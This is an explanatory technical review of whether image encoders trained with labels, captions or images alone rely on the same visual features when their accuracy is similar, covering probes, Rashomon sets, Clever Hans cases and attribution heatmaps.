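# What supervised and self-supervised image encoders rely on when their accuracy is similar

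## Image encoders, how they are trained and how their accuracy is measured

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other models can use. One encoder can serve many downstream tasks, such as sorting chest X-rays or naming the type of truck in a photograph. Supervised encoders learn from labels that people have attached to the images, while self-supervised encoders learn from the images alone. The best encoders of each kind now score about the same on the field's standard test.

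Encoders with similar accuracy can behave differently. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, whose title refers to right answers reached for the wrong reason, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on top of each of several encoders to tell eight kinds of truck apart. The classifier got 85.0% right with CLIP, an encoder trained to match web images with their captions, and 83.8% with an encoder trained on class labels. After the researchers added a printed logo to every image, accuracy fell to 80.5% with CLIP but only to 83.2% with the label-trained encoder.

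The question is whether two image encoders that do a task about equally well, one trained with labels and one without, rely on the same properties of the image.

CLIP is hard to classify as supervised or self-supervised because it is trained on captions, which are written by people but are not class labels. Kauffmann and colleagues count CLIP as unsupervised, while other researchers call such models weakly supervised. "Language-supervised" is a plainer name and distinguishes CLIP from encoders trained without text.

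### Two common networks

Most of the comparisons use one of two designs. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 23 million adjustable weights. Small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns. Each block of layers adds its result to its input, and the network outputs a list of 2,048 numbers.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds one CLS token to gather information from the whole image, and passes all the tokens through layers in which they exchange information. The common ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, 85 million weights and 768 numbers per token.

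### Training with labels

In supervised training the network ends in a layer that gives every class a score. A softmax function turns the scores $v_1, v_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(v_c)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j)}$$

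The cross-entropy loss for an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. After training, researchers remove the scoring layer and keep the rest as the encoder.

### Training without labels

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes self-supervised training as making a target from each image, then applying ordinary supervised learning with that target. The methods differ mainly in what they use as the target.

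Contrastive learning uses the image itself. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, takes a batch of $n$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder computes a representation of every view, and a small extra network, which researchers discard after training, converts the representations into vectors $z$. Each view serves in turn as the anchor, $z^*$. The other view of the same image is its positive, $z^+$, and the $2n-2$ views of other images are its negatives, $\bar{Z}$. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

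$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(z^*, z^+))}{\exp(s(z^*, z^+)) + \sum_{\bar{z} \in \bar{Z}} \exp(s(z^*, \bar{z}))}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors divided by a constant, the temperature. In words: exponentiate the similarity of the anchor to every candidate, and ask what share of the total belongs to its true partner. The loss is close to zero when the anchor resembles its partner far more than anything else in the batch. An encoder that gave every picture the same vector could not get there. With 256 images in the batch, its loss would sit at log 511, or about 6.2.

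The formula has the same form as the cross-entropy loss, but the task is to pick out the other view of the same photograph instead of the correct class. Supervised training teaches the encoder to give photographs of two different garbage trucks the same label. SimCLR treats those photographs as negatives and pushes their representations apart, while it pulls together the representations of two crops of one photograph, whatever those crops share.

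Momentum Contrast (MoCo) uses the same loss but needs less computation to get its negatives. It keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches and reuses them. A second copy of the network produces these vectors, and its weights are a slow moving average of the first copy's weights, which keeps the stored vectors from going out of date too fast.

Barlow Twins does without negatives altogether. It too makes two views of each image, but it then looks at the individual numbers in the output vectors. Over a batch, it computes the correlation $C_{kk'}$ between the $k$-th number for the first views and the $k'$-th number for the second views, and minimizes

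$$\sum_k (1 - C_{kk})^2 + \lambda \sum_k \sum_{k' \neq k} C_{kk'}^2$$

The first term penalises changes in each number when the image is cropped or recoloured. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises overlap in the information that different numbers carry, which rules out the trivial solution of a constant output.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a form of self-distillation in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network of identical design. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives those and several small ones. Both networks turn their outputs into probabilities over a set of unlabeled categories, and the student is trained so that its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for another. The teacher's weights are a moving average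 of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same output for every image. Centering subtracts a running average so that no single category dominates, and sharpening (a low temperature) keeps the probabilities from becoming uniform.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) are instead trained to predict pixels. The method hides a large share of the patches, typically 75%, and gives the encoder only the rest. A second network fills in the hidden patches, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the true pixels. The share is high because, with fewer patches hidden, the network could copy from neighbouring patches.

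CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it pairs images with text. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, with the image's own caption as the positive and the captions of other images as the negatives. Training doesn't use a list of classes, but anything that helps to pick out the right caption lowers the loss, which can include words printed in the picture.

These losses give reasons to expect encoders to rely on different features, although none is defined in terms of outlines, textures or logos. For example, colour distortion in SimCLR penalizes an encoder that depends on an exact hue, whereas MAE has to get the colour right to restore pixels. These expectations are based only on the training recipe and need to be tested on trained encoders.

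### Linear probes, nearest neighbours and fine-tuning

An encoder does not output class names, so researchers have to add a classifier before they can measure its accuracy. They usually use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute the representation of every training image and fit a single linear layer that maps representations to classes. *LeVLJEPA*, a July 2026 paper on training with captions, uses a typical recipe. It takes the 768 numbers of the CLS token from a frozen ViT-B/16, standardizes them and trains one layer on them for 50 passes through the data. For 1,000 classes, that layer has 768,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in the encoder. If so small a layer reaches high accuracy, the encoder's representations must already contain the class information in a form that a linear layer can use.

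Nearest-neighbour scoring requires no classifier training and very little tuning. Caron and colleagues store the representations of all the training images, find the 20 closest to a new image, and choose its label by a vote among the labels of those 20. They use this method because they found that linear-probe results vary considerably with settings such as the learning rate.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on the downstream task, changing the encoder along with the new layer. It can perform far better than a linear probe. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) compares the two approaches on detecting kidney abnormalities, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best linear probe on a frozen encoder called SuPreM reached 0.605, and the fine-tuned version reached 0.840.

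Fine-tuning improves accuracy by changing the encoder's weights, which makes it harder to compare what encoders rely on. A feature that the fine-tuned model uses may have come from pretraining or from the downstream task, and the accuracy score doesn't show which. Linear probes and nearest neighbours use the encoder's representation without changing its weights. In *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) kept their encoders frozen because they wanted to study the learned representation, not its usefulness as a starting point for further training.

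Scores for frozen encoders also depend on the evaluation method, however. Caron and colleagues report that DINO and a clustering method called SwAV, both on ResNet-50, tie at 75.3% under a linear probe, but DINO leads by 67.5% to 65.7% under nearest neighbours. Linear probes also vary. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) fits one probe to the CLS token and another to the average of the patch tokens, and its main results give the higher score. A probe can also give no weight to something that the encoder represents well, so what a truck classifier relies on depends on both the encoder and the probe.

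### How close the scores are

The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised encoders used to be less accurate on it than supervised ones. Uelwer and colleagues list linear-probe results on ResNet-50 of 60.6% for the first MoCo, 69.3% for SimCLR and 75.3% for DINO, compared with 76.5% for supervised training. Caron and colleagues give the supervised ResNet-50 as 79.3%, so DINO was either 1.2 or 4 points behind, depending on the baseline.

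By 2021, self-supervised encoders had already overtaken supervised ones on most other tasks. Kotar and colleagues tested 30 encoders on 20 tasks, comparing the best self-supervised encoder for each task with a single supervised one. The self-supervised encoder did better on 17 tasks, and two of the three exceptions were versions of ImageNet. The comparison slightly favored self-supervised encoders because there were many to choose from.

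By August 2025 the gap on ImageNet had nearly closed too. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a self-supervised vision transformer with 7 billion weights and compared it with the strongest public encoders. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent. ReaL is a relabelled version of the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet is a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

| Encoder | Training | ImageNet | ReaL | ObjectNet |
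|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | class labels | 89.5 | 90.9 | 74.3 |
| PEcore | captions | 89.3 | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 90.5 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4 | 90.4 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3 | 89.9 | 66.4 |

The ViT-22B figures come from an earlier paper that used a slightly different procedure, so ViT-22B's 1.1-point lead over DINOv3 is only approximate. On the cleaner ReaL labels, DINOv3 and the two caption-trained encoders differ by at most 0.1 points. The leading models now usually have nearly equal accuracy, though not every self-supervised encoder is as accurate (Franca scored 84.8% in the same comparison).

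These encoders differ in size and training data as well as in training method, so it is hard to attribute any difference in behaviour to the labels. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem for one pair by training CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, dataset and settings. The two reached similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's representations captured object categories and text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. Neither encoder was trained on class labels, so the finding applies only to training with captions versus training on images alone.

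Two encoders can also have similar accuracy on ImageNet but very different accuracy on other tasks, so a claim of "similar accuracy" needs to specify the task. When Siméoni and colleagues tested how well encoders find pictures of the same artwork in a museum collection, DINOv3 scored 55.4 out of 100 for precision and SigLIP 2 scored 13.9. SigLIP 2 had the advantage in a test on wine bottles. *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) reports that a frozen SigLIP 2 picked the right label out of 1,000 for 94.7% of photographs, compared with 34.1% for a small model of the original 2021 DINO. The differences in size and age between these two models probably explain part of that gap.

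### Three meanings of "attend to"

People often say that one encoder "attends to" the logo and the other to the truck. The phrase can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Attention can refer to the attention weights inside a vision transformer. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens' content, with weights that add up to one. The weights that the CLS token gives to the patches can be drawn as a picture called an attention map. A bright spot on a logo means that content from that position entered the mixture in that layer. Later layers may cancel that content, and by then the token at that position also holds information from elsewhere in the image. A standard ResNet-50 has no such weights, so it does not attend to anything in this sense.

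The phrase can also refer to an attribution map, a heatmap that divides the model's output among the parts of the image. Such maps work for both convolutional networks and transformers, and they describe the output rather than an intermediate step. However, the researcher chooses the rule for dividing the output, and a different rule may produce a different map for the same output.

It can also mean reliance. A model relies on the logo if changing only the logo changes the output. This meaning matters here because reliance determines what happens when the logo is missing or appears on the wrong truck. Attention maps and attribution maps offer clues to reliance, but they are only as good as their agreement with the results of altering the image.

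The truck experiment is a coarse test of reliance, because accuracy changes only when answers flip between right and wrong, and flips in opposite directions cancel out. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which shows that the added logo affected its classifier. The supervised encoder's accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is weaker evidence that the logo did not affect its classifier.

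## Why equal accuracy does not determine which image features are used

Accuracy is a count of right answers on one set of images. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula uses only the classifier's answers, not what in the image led to them. In most collections of photographs, several features go with the class. A garbage truck has a typical outline, for instance, and may also carry a waste company's logo. A classifier that follows the outline is right whenever the outline points to the right class, and a classifier that follows the logo is right whenever the logo does. If the two features are right equally often, both classifiers get the same score, so the score cannot show which feature either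 of them follows.

### A worked example with shape and logo

Suppose a test set has 100 images, half of garbage trucks and half of tow trucks. The truck's shape indicates the correct class in 90 of them, and so does the logo on its door. Classifier A uses only the shape and classifier B uses only the logo, so both are 90% accurate. The two features' errors are independent, so both classifiers are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images.

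| Images | Shape points to | Logo points to | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | right class | right class | right | right |
| 9 | right class | wrong class | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong class | right class | wrong | right |
| 1 | wrong class | wrong class | wrong | wrong |

Both encoders score 90% on the 100 images. They give the same answer on 82 images, made up of 81 that both get right and one that both get wrong. Their wrong answers on that image match because there are only two classes.

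Classifier C, which uses both features, also averages 90%. When shape and logo conflict, it chooses between them at random, and each is right on half of those 18 images.

If the waste company's logo is pasted on every image, replacing any other logo without covering the truck's outline, B labels every image "garbage truck", so its accuracy falls to 50%. A stays at 90%, and C averages 70%. The three classifiers were equally accurate on the original images, but their accuracies differ by up to 40 percentage points on the altered ones.

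Comparing A's and B's answers image by image, as measures of error consistency do, would reveal a difference between them even without the pasted logo. But this depends on the errors of shape and logo being independent. If both were wrong on the same ten images, A and B would agree on all 100. The example also proves only that equally accurate classifiers can differ, not that they usually do, since two classifiers that both follow shape would also be equally accurate.

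### Rashomon sets and decision-basis multiplicity

The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four accounts of one murder. The set of all models that do a task about equally well is called a Rashomon set. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration and $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, the set at tolerance $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \epsilon \}$$

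The original definition, from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018), compares each model with a chosen reference model instead of the best one, and defines $L$ as the expected loss over the whole population of cases instead of the average over a test set. If the loss is the share of wrong answers and the models can use only shape and logo, A, B and C all belong to the set even at $\epsilon = 0$.

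Nobody can list every good neural network, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the pool. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of difference between members of such a set, both of which accuracy can hide. Predictive multiplicity means they give different answers for the same input, as A and B do on 18 images. Decision-basis multiplicity means they give the same answer based on different evidence, as A and B do on the other 82.

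Apicella and colleagues look for decision-basis multiplicity by comparing the attribution maps of models that agree on an image. They warn that different maps do not prove that the models use different causal mechanisms. They also find that the members of a larger Rashomon set (the set of models that perform about equally well) do not necessarily disagree more, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how differently they work.

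*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance more directly, using credit records. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict who would default on a loan, then scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Boosted decision trees and logistic regression were about equally accurate, at 72.3% and 73.1%. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of the trees by 18% and that of the regression by only 2%. Scrambling how much of their revolving credit people had used raised the loss of the trees by 3% and that of the regression by 23%. Images have no ready-made columns to scramble, which is one reason the same question is harder to answer for image encoders.

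### Underspecification

The models in the credit test were of different kinds, but a single training recipe can also produce models that behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score about the same on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on other data, the score is no reason to prefer the one that training produced.

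They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a collection of photographs called JFT-300M, on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the way of setting the initial weights. They ran "stress tests" on all 80 networks using ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged copies of the ImageNet test images. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets, and the ImageNet-C results are for the most severe level of damage.

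| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s have nearly the same accuracy on undamaged images. On pixelated images, the standard deviation of their accuracy is more than 20 times as large, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 17.3% to 22.1%. Accuracy on undamaged images did not predict which networks would be more accurate on pixelated ones. Accuracy varies little when brightness is changed, however, so networks that score alike on undamaged images can differ much more in some kinds of behaviour than in others.

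The experiment does not identify the image features behind these differences. A network might do badly on pixelated images because it relies on fine texture, but accuracy alone is not enough to confirm that. All 50 ResNet-50s learned from the same labels and still differed, so someone comparing one supervised encoder with one self-supervised encoder could mistake a difference between random seeds for an effect of the labels.

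D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong feature. In one example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Such marks can carry information that the rest of the image lacks, so ignoring them would lower the test score. Likewise, if the logo in the truck example gave the right label 95% of the time and the shape still did so 90% of the time, B would score higher than A. Choosing the more accurate classifier would then mean choosing the one that fails when the logo changes.

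### The Clever Hans effect and the horse pictures

Clever Hans was a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming to do arithmetic, when he was actually watching his trainer's reactions. Machine-learning researchers use his name for a model that gets right answers by relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the class.

The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) first reported it in *Analyzing Classifiers*, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of the image by their edges, summarizes how those patches differ from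 a vocabulary of typical ones, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned.

The measure was average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every picture that contains the object above every picture that doesn't.

| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
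| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

A deep network and a Fisher-vector classifier were about equally good at recognizing horses. Attribution maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark, which the benchmark's users had not noticed.

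A heatmap only suggests what a classifier relies on, so the researchers also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These edits are a real-life version of pasting a logo on the trucks, and they are much stronger evidence of reliance than the heatmaps alone.

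A source tag on a fifth of the pictures cannot account for an average precision of 80, so the classifier must have used other features too. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps for horse pictures by similarity and found four patterns. The heat was on a source tag in two of them, on a horse and rider in the third, and on hurdles and other parts of the riding scene in the fourth. A single classifier can thus rely on different features in different pictures, so there may be no single feature that it "really" uses.

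The deep network was also flawed, because it used padding as a sign of aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels, which often added plain blue strips to images of aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers did not notice the problem when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when they grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

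The horse case is a real example of two classifiers with nearly equal scores that relied on different features. Changing the feature in question confirmed the difference. The case provides little evidence about training without labels, because both classifiers learned from labels, they differed greatly in design, and their scores matched on horses but not overall.

### What the encoder keeps and what the classifier uses

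A probe can use a logo only if the encoder has kept information about it, and even then the probe may ignore it. What the encoder keeps can therefore differ from what the probe uses, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show either one.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water, and trained the network on images in which the background always matched the bird. On test images with every combination of bird and background, its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When they replaced the background with plain grey, this rose to 94%, nearly the same as for a network trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%). The network had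 relied heavily on the background, but it could also recognize the birds.

Their second experiment is even closer to the truck example. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder to distinguish, such as a coat or a dress. When both halves always indicated the same class in training, the network relied on the digit. It was then tested on mismatched halves, with the bottom half defining the right answer, and scored 0% on the worst combination. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its representation, using images in which the digit no longer predicted the class. This classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy, which shows that the representation already contained that information.

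When the bottom half showed a car or a truck and the digit matched the class in every training image, the new classifier recovered the bottom half much less well. This problem did not occur when the digit matched the class in 99% of the images. In the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the intended feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the misleading one. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that the network's architecture and pretraining greatly affect how well a new last layer can recover the intended feature. An unused feature may therefore be present in the representation, but researchers have to check.

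Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a probe might favour one feature when both are present. Training normally prefers small weights, and a feature that varies a lot across images needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representation along direction $k$, and $v_k$ the influence of that direction on the score, measured per standard deviation. The penalty on the probe's weights is then

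$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the logo's direction has 25 times the variance of the shape's direction, a probe needs only one twenty-fifth of the squared weight to give the logo the same influence. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that every direction has the same variance. In a simulation, an ordinary probe relied heavily on a misleading feature with a large scale. After whitening, the probe was nearly always right on data where that feature no longer predicted the class, as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples.

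Whitening is a reversible rescaling, so it changes what the probe uses without changing what the representation contains. Two encoders could therefore contain the same information about shape and logo at different scales, and the same probe recipe would produce an A on one and a B on the other. Scaling each number in the representation to the same variance, a common step before fitting a probe, doesn't fully prevent this because the numbers remain correlated.

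In the truck experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues, adding a logo lowered accuracy much less with the supervised encoder than with CLIP. The supervised encoder may have discarded the logo, or its probe may have ignored it. Training another probe to detect the logo from the frozen representation would help to decide between these explanations, provided the logo did not coincide with another feature in the training images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes trained to detect a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on something that merely accompanies it. If the logo appeared only on green trucks, for example, the probe might detect the colour instead. To avoid this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues broke the link between digit and class before training their new classifier.

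### Whether a large and varied test set removes the problem

A natural objection is that the truck example depends on a small and convenient set of images, and that a large, varied test set would separate A from B. Size alone does not. The difference between two classifiers' accuracies is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A) - \mathrm{Acc}(B) = P(A \text{ right}, B \text{ wrong}) - P(A \text{ wrong}, B \text{ right})$$

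In the example, the difference is 9% minus 9%, and it stays at zero when more images of the same kind are added. More images reduce the random error, from about 3 points for a score of 90% on 100 images to 0.3 points on 10,000. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set as giving an estimate of the loss over the population. If A and B tie in the population, adding images only makes the estimate of that tie more precise.

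A more varied test set can help distinguish A from B if it includes images in which the features conflict and one is right more often. Suppose 5% of the test images carry the pasted logo, and B is right on half of those. B's accuracy drops to 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%, while A's stays at 90%. With 10,000 images, a gap of two points is far too large to be chance. But suppose another 5% of the images show trucks half hidden behind a wall, so that A has to guess and B does not. Then both score 88%.

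Scoring each kind of image separately avoids this cancellation. An average can also hide complete failure on rare kinds of image. In the Waterbirds training set, only 240 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the images right but all 240 of these wrong. For this reason, Kirichenko and colleagues report accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handles worst.

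High accuracy rules out some explanations. If the logo indicates the wrong class on 10% of the test images, a classifier that scores 99% cannot be relying on the logo alone. It could still use the logo when the shape is unclear, and would then misclassify images with an unclear shape and a misleading logo.

The objection therefore succeeds when the test set has enough images of every relevant combination of features and researchers report the results for each combination. The question also hardly matters to someone who needs only correct answers on more images of the same kind, because they can use either A or B. Rudin and colleagues point out that, in standard learning theory, any equally complex model in the Rashomon set is as good as any other if future data come from the same distribution as the training data.

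Existing benchmarks seldom meet the condition. ObjectNet separates some encoders that have similar ImageNet accuracy, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, but it changes an object's surroundings, position and viewing angle together, so the gap does not show which of them matters. A much larger pretraining set did not remove the problem for D'Amour and colleagues either. BiT, which was pretrained on the larger set, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and its copies disagreed less often, but they varied more than ResNet-50's copies on images with changed contrast.

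Building a test set with every relevant combination also requires knowing which features are relevant. PASCAL VOC had been in use for years before anyone tested horse pictures without the source tag, and the researchers who did so had first seen the tag highlighted in a heatmap.

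## How an encoder's output is traced back to parts of the image

The heatmaps that exposed the source tag in the horse pictures divided one number, the classifier's score for "horse", among the pixels. A self-supervised encoder has no such score, because none of the numbers in its representation stands for a class. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that this leaves no principled way to choose which number to explain.

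Researchers can trace an encoder's output back to parts of the image in three ways. They can add a classifier and explain its score, explain why the encoder gives two images similar representations, or make a map that needs neither a class nor a second image. The three methods produce maps of different quantities, so the maps can differ for the same encoder and image without any of them being wrong.

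### Explaining the score of an added classifier

The simplest solution is to freeze the encoder, train a linear probe on it and explain the probe's class score. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, did this for supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised encoders, so that they could apply the same attribution methods to all of them. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, and $w_{ck}$ is the probe's weight on that number for class $c$, the class score is, apart from a constant,

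$$s_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, \phi_k(x)$$

For most attribution methods, the map of the score is a weighted sum of the maps of the encoder's individual output numbers, with the same weights that the probe uses to compute the score. If the probe gives no weight to the encoder's response to a logo, the logo will be missing from the map, however strong that response is. The map therefore depends on both the encoder and the probe, including the loss used to train the probe.

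Occlusion, one of four attribution methods that come up repeatedly in this research, covers part of the image and measures how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Occlusion is close to a direct test of reliance, because it changes the image and measures the effect. But a grey square also makes the image unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warn in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

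Their own method, Integrated Gradients, is based on the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. The gradient by itself can miss an important pixel. Suppose the score rises in step with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel has raised the score from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and averages the gradient of the score $F$ along a gradual change from the baseline to the real image:

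$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the score. Over a full image, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. If it is black, every black pixel gets zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the pixel belongs to a black logo that determines the answer.

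Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer's output is a stack of small grids, called activation maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM weights every activation map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the score $s$ over its $Z$ positions, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

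$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM can trace any differentiable output back to the image, including a word in a caption. It is fast, but its map is coarse. For a ResNet-50, the map is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to 32 × 32 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the score backwards through the network. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the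 next layer, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

The relevance in each layer adds up to the original score, and the relevance that reaches the pixels forms the heatmap. Positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1, a total of 2. Dividing the relevance in proportion to their contributions gives the inputs 9 and −3. These add up to 6, but both are large because the contributions partly cancel. A common variant, LRP-γ, reduces this effect by multiplying positive weights by $1 + \gamma$. With γ = 0.5, the same inputs receive about 7.7 and −1.7. Both versions count as LRP, because Bach and colleagues define it by constraints that many rules satisfy.

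Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every possible image, because it depends on the networks' internal connections. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. Two encoders trained in different ways will also differ internally, so some of the difference between their LRP maps could come from these internal differences alone.

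### Explaining the similarity of two images

A probe needs a task and labels, but a comparison of two images needs neither. The usual measure of similarity for this purpose is the dot product of the two representations. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

$$y(x, x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\, \phi_m(x')$$

Because of the multiplication, a logo in one image raises the similarity only if something in the other image activates the same numbers. For this reason, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey of the same problem in language models, concludes that a method has to score pairs of parts, one from each input, rather than score each input's parts separately.

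BiLRP, from Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, does this by combining ordinary LRP maps. If the representation has $h$ numbers, or units, then

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

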